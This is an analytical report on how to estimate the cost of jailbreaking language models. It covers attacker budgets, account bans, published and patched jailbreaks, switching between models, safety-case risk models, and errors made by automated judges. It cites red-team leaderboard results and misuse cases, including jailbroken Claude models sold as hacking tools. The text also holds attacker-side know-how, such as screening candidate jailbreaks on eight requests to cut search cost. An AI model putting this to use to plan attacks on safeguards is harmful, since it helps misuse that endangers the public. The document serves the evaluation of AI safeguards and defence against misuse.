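An attacker pays to find a universal jailbreak only once, so the average cost per answer falls with each use. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets raises the cost only a little. Suppose a jailbreak costs $5,000 to find and 10 cents to use. Ten answers cost about $500 each, but 100,000 answers cost 15 cents each. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after 1,000 uses, each answer has cost $5.10. For a scalable attack, how long a jailbreak lasts can matter as much as what it cost to find.

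*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on one such business, a commercial hacking tool that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built on jailbroken Claude models. Google describes another, Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as having its own model but which relies on jailbroken commercial ones. A dollar figure based on list prices overstates the cost to criminals who don't pay for their queries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one group stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

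Security engineers designed the traditional worst-case view for the determined attacker with one target. He keeps trying until he succeeds or runs out of money, and he doesn't care what the attack costs other people on average. The useful figure is W(b), the highest success rate any method reaches within his whole budget. If he has $150, B is slightly safer than A.

An attacker's method can matter as much as his budget. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 costs $102 for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests before testing it fully, and $719 for one who skips that check. An attacker with $300 could expect to succeed only if he thought to run the check.

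The evaluator should measure W(b) on the requests this attacker wants answered. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* observes that an attacker who must put effort into each target has to choose targets of above-average value. A person willing to spend weeks on one answer probably wants help with a weapon, not an insult, so a cost curve that mixes both kinds of request would make his task look easier than it is.

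### Few tries before a ban

Some attackers run out of tries before money. A developer may ban their accounts, or a failed attempt may alert the target, which Irregular says of state groups attacking a particular live system. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a comparison of attacks and defences, allows for this by giving all attacks in a category the same query limit, which represents both the price of queries and the risk that repeated suspicious ones are noticed.

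Detection can reverse a ranking. Suppose that every dollar of unsuccessful attack carries a 5% chance of a permanent ban. An attacker on B who restarts after each dollar succeeds with probability 2% on each try, and otherwise faces the 5% risk. His chance of succeeding before the ban is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05),

or about 29%. On A he has to survive at least $80 of suspicious activity, and his chance is about 0.7%. So the model with nearly twice the mean cost is about 40 times as likely to break.

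If a banned attacker can buy a new account, the ban is just another cost. At $20 an account, the expected cost per success on B rises from $50 to $99. The developer can raise that cost further by making accounts harder to replace, for example by checking customers' identities.

Feng and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks can change as the number of tries grows, so the evaluator has to measure the success rate at the number of tries the attacker will get.

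### Publication and patching

When someone publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The harm then depends on the chance that somebody finds a reusable jailbreak and publishes it, the number of people who copy it each day, and the number of days before a fix works.

In the mixed population above, someone is almost certain to break either model. Suppose the break is reusable, the finder publishes it, 200 people a day copy it, and the developer takes five days to block it. Copying would then add about 1,000 successful attacks on either model, far more than the 10 or 22 that attackers achieved by themselves. Halving the time to a fix would prevent 500 of the copied attacks. None of this applies if B's easy breaks are pure luck, because then there is nothing to copy.

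Before publication, the relevant cost is that of the first success by any attacker, so the minimum across many attackers is a better guide than the average, provided it includes the cost of failed searches.

Patching an attack doesn't usually raise the attack cost back to what it was before the attack was discovered. Timm and colleagues write that companies patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks, but the underlying mechanism still works in a new version. For this reason, they took most of their own building blocks from public sources and adapted them. After a patch, an attacker therefore needs to adapt the known attack, which may cost much less than discovering it did.

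People who find jailbreaks can also sell them, in which case a buyer's cost is the asking price rather than the cost of search. In principle, a developer could keep that price from falling too low by buying jailbreaks itself whenever the attackers it worries about could afford them. It is hard to say whether this would work, since a seller can sell the same jailbreak to an attacker as well.

### Switching between models

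Many attackers don't care which model helps them. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others until they give up, attract enough attention to get caught, or find a model they can break. The costs in FAR.AI's test differed by more than a hundredfold, so an attacker would have good reason to try other models.

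When two models are available, attackers can choose the one that suits their budget. In the mixed population above, attackers with $1 or $50 would choose B and those with $150 would choose A. Without restarts, they would succeed 32 times in total, compared with 10 if only A were available and about 22 if only B were. Adding a model can therefore increase harm even if the added model is the more robust one by mean cost.

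Attackers' ability to switch models also limits what one developer can achieve. Suppose three equally capable models cost $60, $300 and $14,000 to break. Raising the $14,000 cost to $1 million would not stop an attacker who can switch, and raising the $60 cost to $14,000 would only increase his cost to $300. Ehghaghi and colleagues say the defender's goal should be a cost floor high enough to deter realistic attackers. When attackers can switch, that floor is the lowest cost of breaking any suitable model.

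A model is suitable only if it can give the attacker the answer, so one that breaks for $1 but can't supply it is no substitute for one that can. If the best-defended model is also the most capable, its safeguards protect something that attackers can't get elsewhere, at least until other models become as capable.

Some evidence suggests that attackers choose models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 describes one case in which somebody had illicitly copied a stronger model's abilities. All the other cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic credits safeguards with greatly reducing Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. But the report covers only selected cases that Anthropic detected, and attackers may have had other reasons to use the older or cheaper models.

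### Harms that add up and single catastrophes

Some harms grow with the number of successful attacks. A thousand scam messages do roughly a thousand times as much damage as one. For these harms, the defender should look at the expected number of successes, N × F(b). Other harms are so large that the defender cares mainly about whether any attack succeeds, so the relevant figure is the probability of at least one success, 1 − (1 − F(b))^N.

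When successes are rare, the expected number of successes and the chance of at least one are almost equal. If 1,000 attackers each have a one in a million chance, both are about 0.001. They diverge once the defender expects several successes. Suppose safety training cuts the share of cheap breaks on B from 2% to 1%. The expected number of successes among 1,000 casual attackers falls from 20 to 10, which is a real improvement if the harm from each success adds up. But the chance of at least one success stays above 99.99%. To bring that chance below 1%, the developer would have to cut the share to about one in 100,000.

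This seems to be the best argument for judging models by the extreme low tail when the danger is a biological weapon. However, it treats a jailbreak as if it were the catastrophe. A person who gets the answers still has to obtain materials, do the work and avoid the police, and most people would fail. If each jailbreak has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, 20 jailbreaks give about a 2% chance of one and 10 give about 1%. Even though a single disaster would be unacceptable, halving the number of jailbreaks would still roughly halve the risk.

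The low tail matters most when a successful attack leads quickly and reliably to harm, as when a hidden instruction makes an AI agent leak a secret file. It also matters when one successful attack can spread, as a published jailbreak does.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

A model of this kind can support a decision about whether to release an AI system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, for a hypothetical developer. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the work. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the purpose is to let developers set thresholds on the measured effectiveness of safeguards for a given level of risk.

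The example concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who try to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team, people whom the developer pays to attack the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each member gets answered over time.
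3. A separate test measures how long it takes to get round an account ban, and the developer adds that time to the red team's results.
4. The developer combines the results into E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. This is a random quantity with a whole distribution, not a single average.
5. Experts estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how long they are willing to work, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success would do.
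6. The developer calculates the expected harm with and without the assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

The expected harm in a year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that someone who works for a time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to work. This is the harm model from earlier with time in place of money. The attempts are the N attackers, f gives the spread of their budgets, and p takes the place of the cost curve, except that success now means causing the harm and not just breaking the model.

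The developer calculates the risk three times, using a different p for a world without the assistant, for an assistant without safeguards, and for the assistant with its safeguards. (The printed formula for a world without the assistant has the wrong p in it, apparently by mistake.) The safeguards enter through the equation

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where Q is the number of requests a novice makes per week. Someone who could put r requests to an unprotected assistant in r/Q weeks now needs E(r) weeks more to get equally far.

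Suppose novices make ten attempts a year. Half give up after 10 weeks and the other half after 20. Each week of work raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points without an assistant and by 0.5 points with an unprotected one. Each success does $100 million of damage.

| Situation | Expected successes per year | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.15 | none |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.75 | $60 million |
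| Each week of useful work takes another week of evasion | 0.375 | $22.5 million |
| A jailbreak takes six weeks to find, then always works | 0.45 | $30 million |
| Someone has published the jailbreak | 0.75 | $60 million |

E(r) is a distribution, and its mean can mislead. Suppose that half of novices find a jailbreak at once and half need 20 weeks, so that the mean is 10 weeks. Of the novices who would give up after 10 weeks, half get full use of the assistant, and each of those has a 5% chance of success. A developer who used the mean would wrongly conclude that none of them get any help.

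Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

- An attempt can succeed only if it takes at least two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- The attempts are independent.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
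- They make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from making more.

The paper acknowledges that some of these assumptions are false, but says the developer can make all of them conservative, so that they overstate the risk. The independence assumption probably does little damage, because the expected number of successes is the same even if attempts succeed or fail together. The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is more worrying, because a widely reported jailbreak might inspire people who would otherwise never have tried. The risk model also needs a small correction for very strong safeguards. It assumes that novices keep struggling with the safeguards when they could stop using the assistant, so if evasion takes long enough, the formula gives a lower risk with the assistant than without it.

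The red-team test is deliberately cautious in several ways. The red team is more skilled than the average novice, can start with the easiest requests, and can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. The hypothetical developer also updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks from black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

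The red team keeps searching after release, and the developer promises to act within a month if the estimated risk is about to exceed its limit. To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause the harm within days, and they leave such cases as an open question. The method therefore suits slow attempts to build a weapon much better than quick cyberattacks.

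The paper describes its model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also acknowledges that choosing cautious values everywhere isn't a complete answer, because the result may then raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

### When nobody knows the attackers

One objection is that defenders don't know how many attackers there are or what they can spend. The harm model therefore multiplies a measured cost curve by guesses. If the guess at N is ten times too high, so is the expected harm.

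People who have tried to make such estimates share the concern. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, each built from the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. AI increased the total risk in seven of the nine. All four factors contributed and none was consistently the main cause, so a developer needs good estimates of all four. The paper recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions at present. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to ask experts for ranges and carry their uncertainty through to the final estimate by simulation. The result reflects that uncertainty more accurately, but it is still limited by what the experts know.

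It is also getting harder to guess an attacker's budget from the type of attacker. Anthropic reports that a political activist with stolen keys, several criminals working separately and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims. It says each campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

The usual advice is to publish the whole cost curve and let readers decide which attackers to consider. A bank can look at the curve around $10,000, and a homework app can look at it around $1. This advice is mostly right, because a single figure also depends on a guess about attackers, and readers can't see that guess. The mean, for example, assumes that attackers' budgets are evenly spread.

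A reader often needs to know little about attackers' budgets. To choose between A and B when attackers can't restart, the reader only needs to know whether more than 49 attackers have $1 to $80 for each one who has $120 to $200. Many people would be fairly confident about that even if they couldn't estimate the size of either group. If the curves don't cross, the reader needs no estimate at all.

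But the curve alone isn't always enough. It doesn't show whether the cheap breaks on B come from luck, weak requests or a reusable strategy, and B's chance of surviving an attacker with $150 is 98% or 5% depending on which it is. Most readers also know less about attackers than the developer does. A customer doesn't know how many people tried to jailbreak a model last month, while the developer has at least a partial count from its monitoring and account bans.

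## Estimating cost when attacks fail and judges err

Evaluators can only estimate a model's true cost curve from a limited number of trials. They stop some trials before the attack succeeds, and they usually rely on another AI model to judge which attacks succeeded. The resulting errors can badly distort one statistic without much affecting another.

### Trials that end too soon

For the ten trials with a budget of $100 each, leaving out the two censored trials gives a mean cost of $37.25. Counting them as $100 each gives $49.80. Both figures are below the true mean, because success in each censored trial would have cost more than $100. Leaving them out also lowers the median from $40 to $22.

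The $49.80 is correct as a restricted mean, the average amount that an attacker who gives up at $100 spends per trial. Restricted means are a fair way to compare models if evaluators use the same cutoff for all of them.

Simple counting gives the cost curve only when every trial has the same budget. Suppose the evaluator had stopped one of the ten trials at $20, just before it would have succeeded at $22, and another at $50 instead of letting it succeed at $75. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study early, and they usually solve it with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The estimated share of unbroken trials starts at 100% and, at each cost where an attack succeeds, is multiplied by the fraction of trials still running that do not succeed at that cost.

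| Cost | Trials still running | What happens | Estimated share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 10 | success | 90% |
| $12 | 9 | success | 80% |
| $15 | 8 | success | 70% |
| $20 | 7 | evaluator stops one | 70% |
| $40 | 6 | success | 58.3% |
| $41 | 5 | success | 46.7% |
| $50 | 4 | evaluator stops one | 46.7% |
| $90 | 3 | success | 31.1% |
| $100 | 2 | evaluator stops both | 31.1% |

At $40, for example, five of the six running trials survive, and 70% × 5/6 is 58.3%. In general, if dᵢ of the nᵢ running trials succeed at the i-th cost, the share unbroken at cost c is

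S(c) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂)…,

with one factor for each cost up to c at which a trial succeeds. The cost curve F(c) is 1 − S(c), so it reaches 69% at $100, and the median is $41. If the evaluator had instead left out the two trials he stopped early, F($15) would have been 3 out of 8, or 37.5%, even though all ten trials ran to $15 and only three had succeeded. Beyond $100 the estimate gives no information.

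The method works only if the evaluator's reason for stopping a trial is unrelated to how likely the attack is to succeed. If the evaluator abandons trials that look hopeless, the estimate treats them as just as likely to succeed as the trials that continued, and the model looks weaker than it is. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues therefore fix the number of tries for each prompt before they see any response (*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, 2025).

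For each prompt, Davidov and colleagues predict the minimum number of responses the model should produce before its first unsafe one. They calibrate these predictions to hold 90% of the time across new prompts, so each is close to a low percentile. In a test with about 30 million responses from a small Llama model, the predictions held close to 90% of the time. The guarantee is an average over prompts, so it might fail for the prompts that look safest, and it no longer applies if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

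*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis, the branch of statistics that includes Kaplan–Meier, to AI agents. It counts how many strategies an automated attacker tries before the agent completes a harmful task, up to a limit such as ten. The summary score adds up the share of tasks the attacker has achieved by the first strategy, by the second, and so on. With a limit of ten, an agent that always breaks on the first strategy scores 10, and one that never breaks scores 0.

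This figure separates agents that end with the same success rate but break at different speeds. But it is still a kind of mean, so it can hide a minority of tasks in which an agent breaks early. An agent that breaks on the first strategy in 10% of tasks and never in the others scores 1, the same as an agent that always breaks on the tenth strategy.

Talokar and colleagues also estimate how an attack's language changes the hazard, the chance that the next strategy succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. Their method assumes that a given language multiplies the hazard by the same factor for every strategy. An evaluator who compared two models this way would be assuming that their cost curves never cross, in which case the choice of statistic doesn't matter.

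That assumption failed in a related test. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) counted how many rounds of pressure, up to a limit of eight, it took for nine models to abandon a correct answer. Several of the factors studied, such as abrupt changes of subject, did not multiply the hazard by a constant amount. Because the study tracked wrong answers rather than safeguard failures, its result is only a reason to check the assumption before relying on it for attack costs.

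### When every attack fails

If no trial succeeds, total spending divided by the number of successes is infinite. But the test shows only that successes are rare. Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

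For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n trials without a success, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n.

The rule also gives a lower bound on the expected cost per success. If 100 trials at $50 each all fail, the success rate is below 3%, so a success costs more than $50 / 0.03, or $1,667, on average. This is a third of the $5,000 spent, and the bound is a third of the total for any number of trials of equal cost. For Irregular's comparison of failure after $10,000 with failure after $2, the bounds are about $3,333 and 67 cents.

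The $1,667 bound applies to an attacker who spends up to $50 on every try. For an attacker who gives up after $1, the same test amounts to 100 failed tries at $1 each and shows only that a success costs more than about $33. Model B, which costs this attacker $50 per success, could pass the test. The bound also covers only the attack methods the evaluator tried, as do FAR.AI's lower bounds for the strongest models.

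A single success doesn't make the estimate much more precise. One success in 100 tries is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.025% to 5.4%, according to the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Beyer and colleagues use for success rates. If each try costs $1, the estimated cost per success is $100, but the true cost could be anywhere from about $18 to $3,950. Two models whose published costs differ tenfold may be equally robust if each figure comes from one success.

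### How many trials a percentile needs

The same reasoning gives the number of trials an evaluator needs to claim that a low percentile of attack cost is above some value c. If the 5th percentile were c or less, each trial would have at least a 5% chance of succeeding within c, and the chance of 59 trials all failing would be at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%. So if none of 59 trials succeeds within c, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the 5th percentile is above c.

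| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed if none succeeds within c | Trials needed if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile is above c | 29 | 46 |
| 5th percentile is above c | 59 | 93 |
| 1st percentile is above c | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1th percentile is above c | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

An aircraft engineer who makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution needs the same 299 specimens for an A-basis value. The evaluator has to choose c and the number of trials in advance so that he can't keep testing until a lucky run supports the claim. He can stop every trial at c because later results don't affect the claim, so 59 trials with c at $50 cost at most $2,950.

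The lowest observed cost is more informative when the evaluator reports the number of trials. With 95% confidence, the lowest cost in 59 completed trials is a lower bound on the 5th percentile, and the lowest in 299 is a lower bound on the 1st percentile.

The spread of costs affects how precisely an evaluator can measure each statistic. The following figures are for a lognormal distribution with a median of $100, in which about two thirds of trials cost between $14 and $739. They assume every trial runs until it succeeds.

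| Statistic | True value | Typical error with 100 trials | Typical error with 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $739 | 73% | 7% |
| Median | $100 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 5th percentile | $3.73 | about 42% | 4% |
| Observed minimum | depends on the number of trials | a factor of 2.4 | a factor of 1.8 |

The mean is harder to measure here than the 5th percentile because a few very expensive trials strongly affect it. If costs varied less, the mean could be at least as precise as the median. The minimum hardly becomes more precise with extra trials, and its typical value drops from about 70 cents with 100 trials to about 5 cents with 10,000.

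### When the judge is wrong

All these calculations assume the evaluator knows which trials succeeded. Suppose 1,000 trials at $10 each all fail, but the judge mistakes 2% of the failures for successes. The evaluator would count about 20 successes and report an expected cost of about $500 per success. With a perfect judge, the evaluator would report no successes after spending $10,000, and a lower bound of about $3,333 on the expected cost per success.

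The observed minimum and 1st percentile also come from false successes, so both are meaningless. The median is still correctly estimated to be above the budget. False positives distort the minimum and low percentiles most, and no percentile below the judge's false-positive rate is reliable unless someone checks the successes.

False negatives do less harm. If the judge misses 25% of real successes in a set of trials with a fixed total cost, the measured cost per success is a third too high, so a true cost of $300 appears as $400. The observed minimum cost is wrong only if the judge misses the cheapest success.

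False positives accumulate when a judge checks many responses in each trial. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 responses each, if its errors were independent. With that judge, a model that nobody could break would seem to break after 100 responses on average, and its cost curve would look ordinary. This error distorts results most for the strongest models, because attacks on them rarely succeed, so false positives make up more of the recorded successes.

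Judge errors can also change the ranking of models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. In their example, attacks succeed half of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

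An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can turn the formula round:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

When successes are rare, the corrected success rate is very sensitive to the judge's false-positive rate. With a measured success rate of 2.5%, a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the true success rate is about 0.7%. If the false-positive rate is really 2.4%, the true success rate is about 0.14%, and each success costs about five times as much. Few evaluators know the false-positive rate precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

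Published error rates may not help, because judges do worse on some attacks and models than on others. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses and found that the success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people label 6,642 responses to attacks and found that automated judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Another judge had already flagged every response in that sample as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. The finding therefore applies to responses that are hard to judge, which are also the ones that produce false successes.

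In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. This attack samples a large number of responses, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag one as harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged responses are really harmful, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 83%, provided the judge's errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, since a judge can misread the same request the same way every time.

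A crude judge can badly misstate how often an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96% when judged by a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when judged by a language model that assessed whether the answer was useful. On one model, many of the supposed successes were responses that only translated the request back into English.

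Some false successes come from the request, not the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked how adult website subscriptions work. A model that answers this immediately hasn't broken any sensible rule, but its answer counts as a successful attack that took one query. A few such requests are enough to fix a model's minimum attack cost at one query, however well its safeguards work on the others.

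People can remove most of these errors by reading the results that the judge marked as successes, starting with those that had the lowest attack cost. In the example with 1,000 failed trials, they would read 20 results. Beyer and colleagues recommend such checks especially for attacks with many tries, and suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. This won't reveal successes that the judge missed, so an evaluator should also read a random sample of the results marked as failures.

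### One try against many

Even with perfect judges, two success rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival on the same model. The paper counted a request as broken by its own attack if the most harmful-looking of 392 responses passed the judge, but it gave the rival attack only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two percentages are points on different cost curves at very different costs, so they don't show which attack is more efficient.

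Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition works alone. They sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had a success rate of 88%, and many were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that much of some attacks' apparent success comes from the number of tries. An evaluator can check this by trying the plain request as many times as the attack.

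Like Feng and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests when allowed up to 25 responses, while an attack allowed only one response succeeded on 32%. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and the other on 66%. The lower limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The test covered only 50 requests, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment.

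The same problem affects comparisons over time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that differences in robustness can be hard to tell from differences in how evaluators ran the test. If a model's attack cost doubles between two versions of a benchmark, the evaluator needs to run the old model on the new version before crediting the developer.

### Whether the same attack works again

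Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, asked how far reported success rates depend on luck. They tested four attacks on five openly published models, and counted an attack as successful only if the judge called it harmful several times in a row. When they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

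The drop of 12 to 24 points disappeared when the researchers made the judge deterministic, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response. The drop therefore came from the judge's inconsistency and is not evidence that many jailbreaks work only once. With ten verdicts required, making the judge's choices more random cut the measured success rate of one unchanged attack from 86% to 32%.

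A deterministic judge gives repeatable results, but it can make the same mistake every time, so an evaluator still has to compare its verdicts with people's. Monteuuis and colleagues also found that the usual setting for deterministic output doesn't guarantee it on commercial services. When they sent harmless questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times each at that setting, its answers matched exactly only 58.5% of the time.

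Ten successes in a row is also too strict a standard for most attackers. A jailbreak that works 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of meeting it, yet an attacker who can try again needs only 1.25 tries on average to get an answer. If each try costs 10 cents, the unreliability adds an average of 2.5 cents to the cost of an answer. Unreliability matters much more if the developer closes the attacker's account after one failure.

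## What published evaluations of frontier models report

Several organisations publish robustness figures for frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. The figures measure different things, such as the dollars an attacker spends per universal jailbreak, the hours an expert needs to find one, or the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Some of the best-defended models appear considerably more robust by one measure than by another.

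### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, which the organisation launched in July 2026, has unusually detailed cost figures. Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of four developers on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Of their 1,500 prepared attacks, a program put together 1,000 at random and an experienced tester specified the other 500. A full test would have taken more than two million requests, so the researchers screened the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

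1. Try every attack on 8 requests, and keep it if it succeeds on at least half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, and again keep those that succeed on at least half.
3. Run the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeds on at least 75% counts as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

The screening rejects few effective attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests passes the first stage 97% of the time, while one that works on 25% passes 11% of the time.

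| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of successes, so the random search cost about $3,650 in total for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The per-success figures are expected costs for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches the way FAR.AI did.

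The table counts an attack once if it is universal in at least one domain. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, although FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The $58 is therefore not the price of help with a biological weapon. The expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, so whether the new version is more robust depends on which domain the attacker targets.

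The 75% bar also excludes an attack that works on 70% of a domain's requests, although such an attack would satisfy most attackers who need one particular answer.

Timm and colleagues also sent each request to each model ten times with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. The tie between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence that they are similar at the low tail of attack cost, because a single success in 3,600 responses could easily be the judge's mistake. Their attack costs on the leaderboard differ at least fiftyfold. Grok's 15 are harder to attribute to judging errors, and they suggest that an attacker could get it to answer about 4% of the requests by sending each one up to ten times without a jailbreak.

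### The cost of finding one jailbreak

An attacker usually needs one universal jailbreak, not 63, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who takes the prepared attacks in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If at least half succeed, he continues to 103 requests, and he stops at the first attack that passes the 75% bar. He needs 103 because he wants an 80% chance of accepting an attack that really works on 85% of requests and only a 5% chance of accepting one that works on just 75%. His expected cost is

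c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

Here c is the average price of a request, s is the share of attacks that pass the first 8 requests, and V is the number of attacks in the pool. W is the number of attacks the attacker could expect to pass both tests, so V/W is roughly how many he tries before one passes. R corrects for near-duplicates.

Suppose a request costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks pass the first test, and 50 out of 1,000 would pass both. Without near-duplicates, the attacker uses 17.5 requests per attack and tries 20 attacks, which costs $17.50. If he skipped the first test and ran every attack on 103 requests, he would spend $103.

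To calculate R, the researchers compare the techniques that make up each pair of attacks, leaving out any that all attacks share. The overlap of a pair is the number of techniques in both attacks divided by the number in either. If each has four techniques and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or a third. For n equally successful attacks with the same overlap ρ between every pair, the correction works out as

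R = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

For ten attacks, R ranges from 1 if they are entirely different to 10 if they are identical. With an overlap of a third, R is 4, so the correction quadruples the estimated cost.

The reasoning behind the correction is that ten variants of one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. That is true for a developer, who may be able to block all ten variants with one fix, but it is less convincing for the attacker in the formula. If 10 of 100 attacks work and he tries them in random order, he needs about nine tries on average to succeed, whether or not the ten are alike. The correction fits an attacker who has to put together his own list and might miss the one idea that works.

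The correction can also nearly cancel the effect of having more successes. Suppose two models are tested on a pool of 1,000 attacks with an overlap of a third. If ten attacks work on the first model, the formula gives 100 × 4, equivalent to going through 400 attacks to break it. If a hundred work on the second, it gives 10 × 34, or 340, which is only 15% fewer despite ten times as many working attacks.

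### The $14,200 lower bound

When no attack passes, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then set W to 3, following the rule of three, and report the result as a lower bound with 95% confidence.

This bound is much less reliable than the finite prices. Under the formula, it should depend on the price of a request, which varies between models, but it is $14,200 for every model and domain without a find. It should also depend on whether the attacker screens attacks with a first test. If nothing passes that test, an attacker who screens uses 8 requests per attack and one who doesn't uses 103, so the bound with screening should be about a thirteenth of the bound without it. The published bound is the same for both, but if $14,200 is right without screening, the formula gives only about $1,100 with it.

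The same doubt applies to Grok's result in biology. FAR.AI reports more than $14,200 there too, but it spent only about $3,650 on its whole random search of Grok. Applying the rule of three to that spending would give a bound of at most about $1,200.

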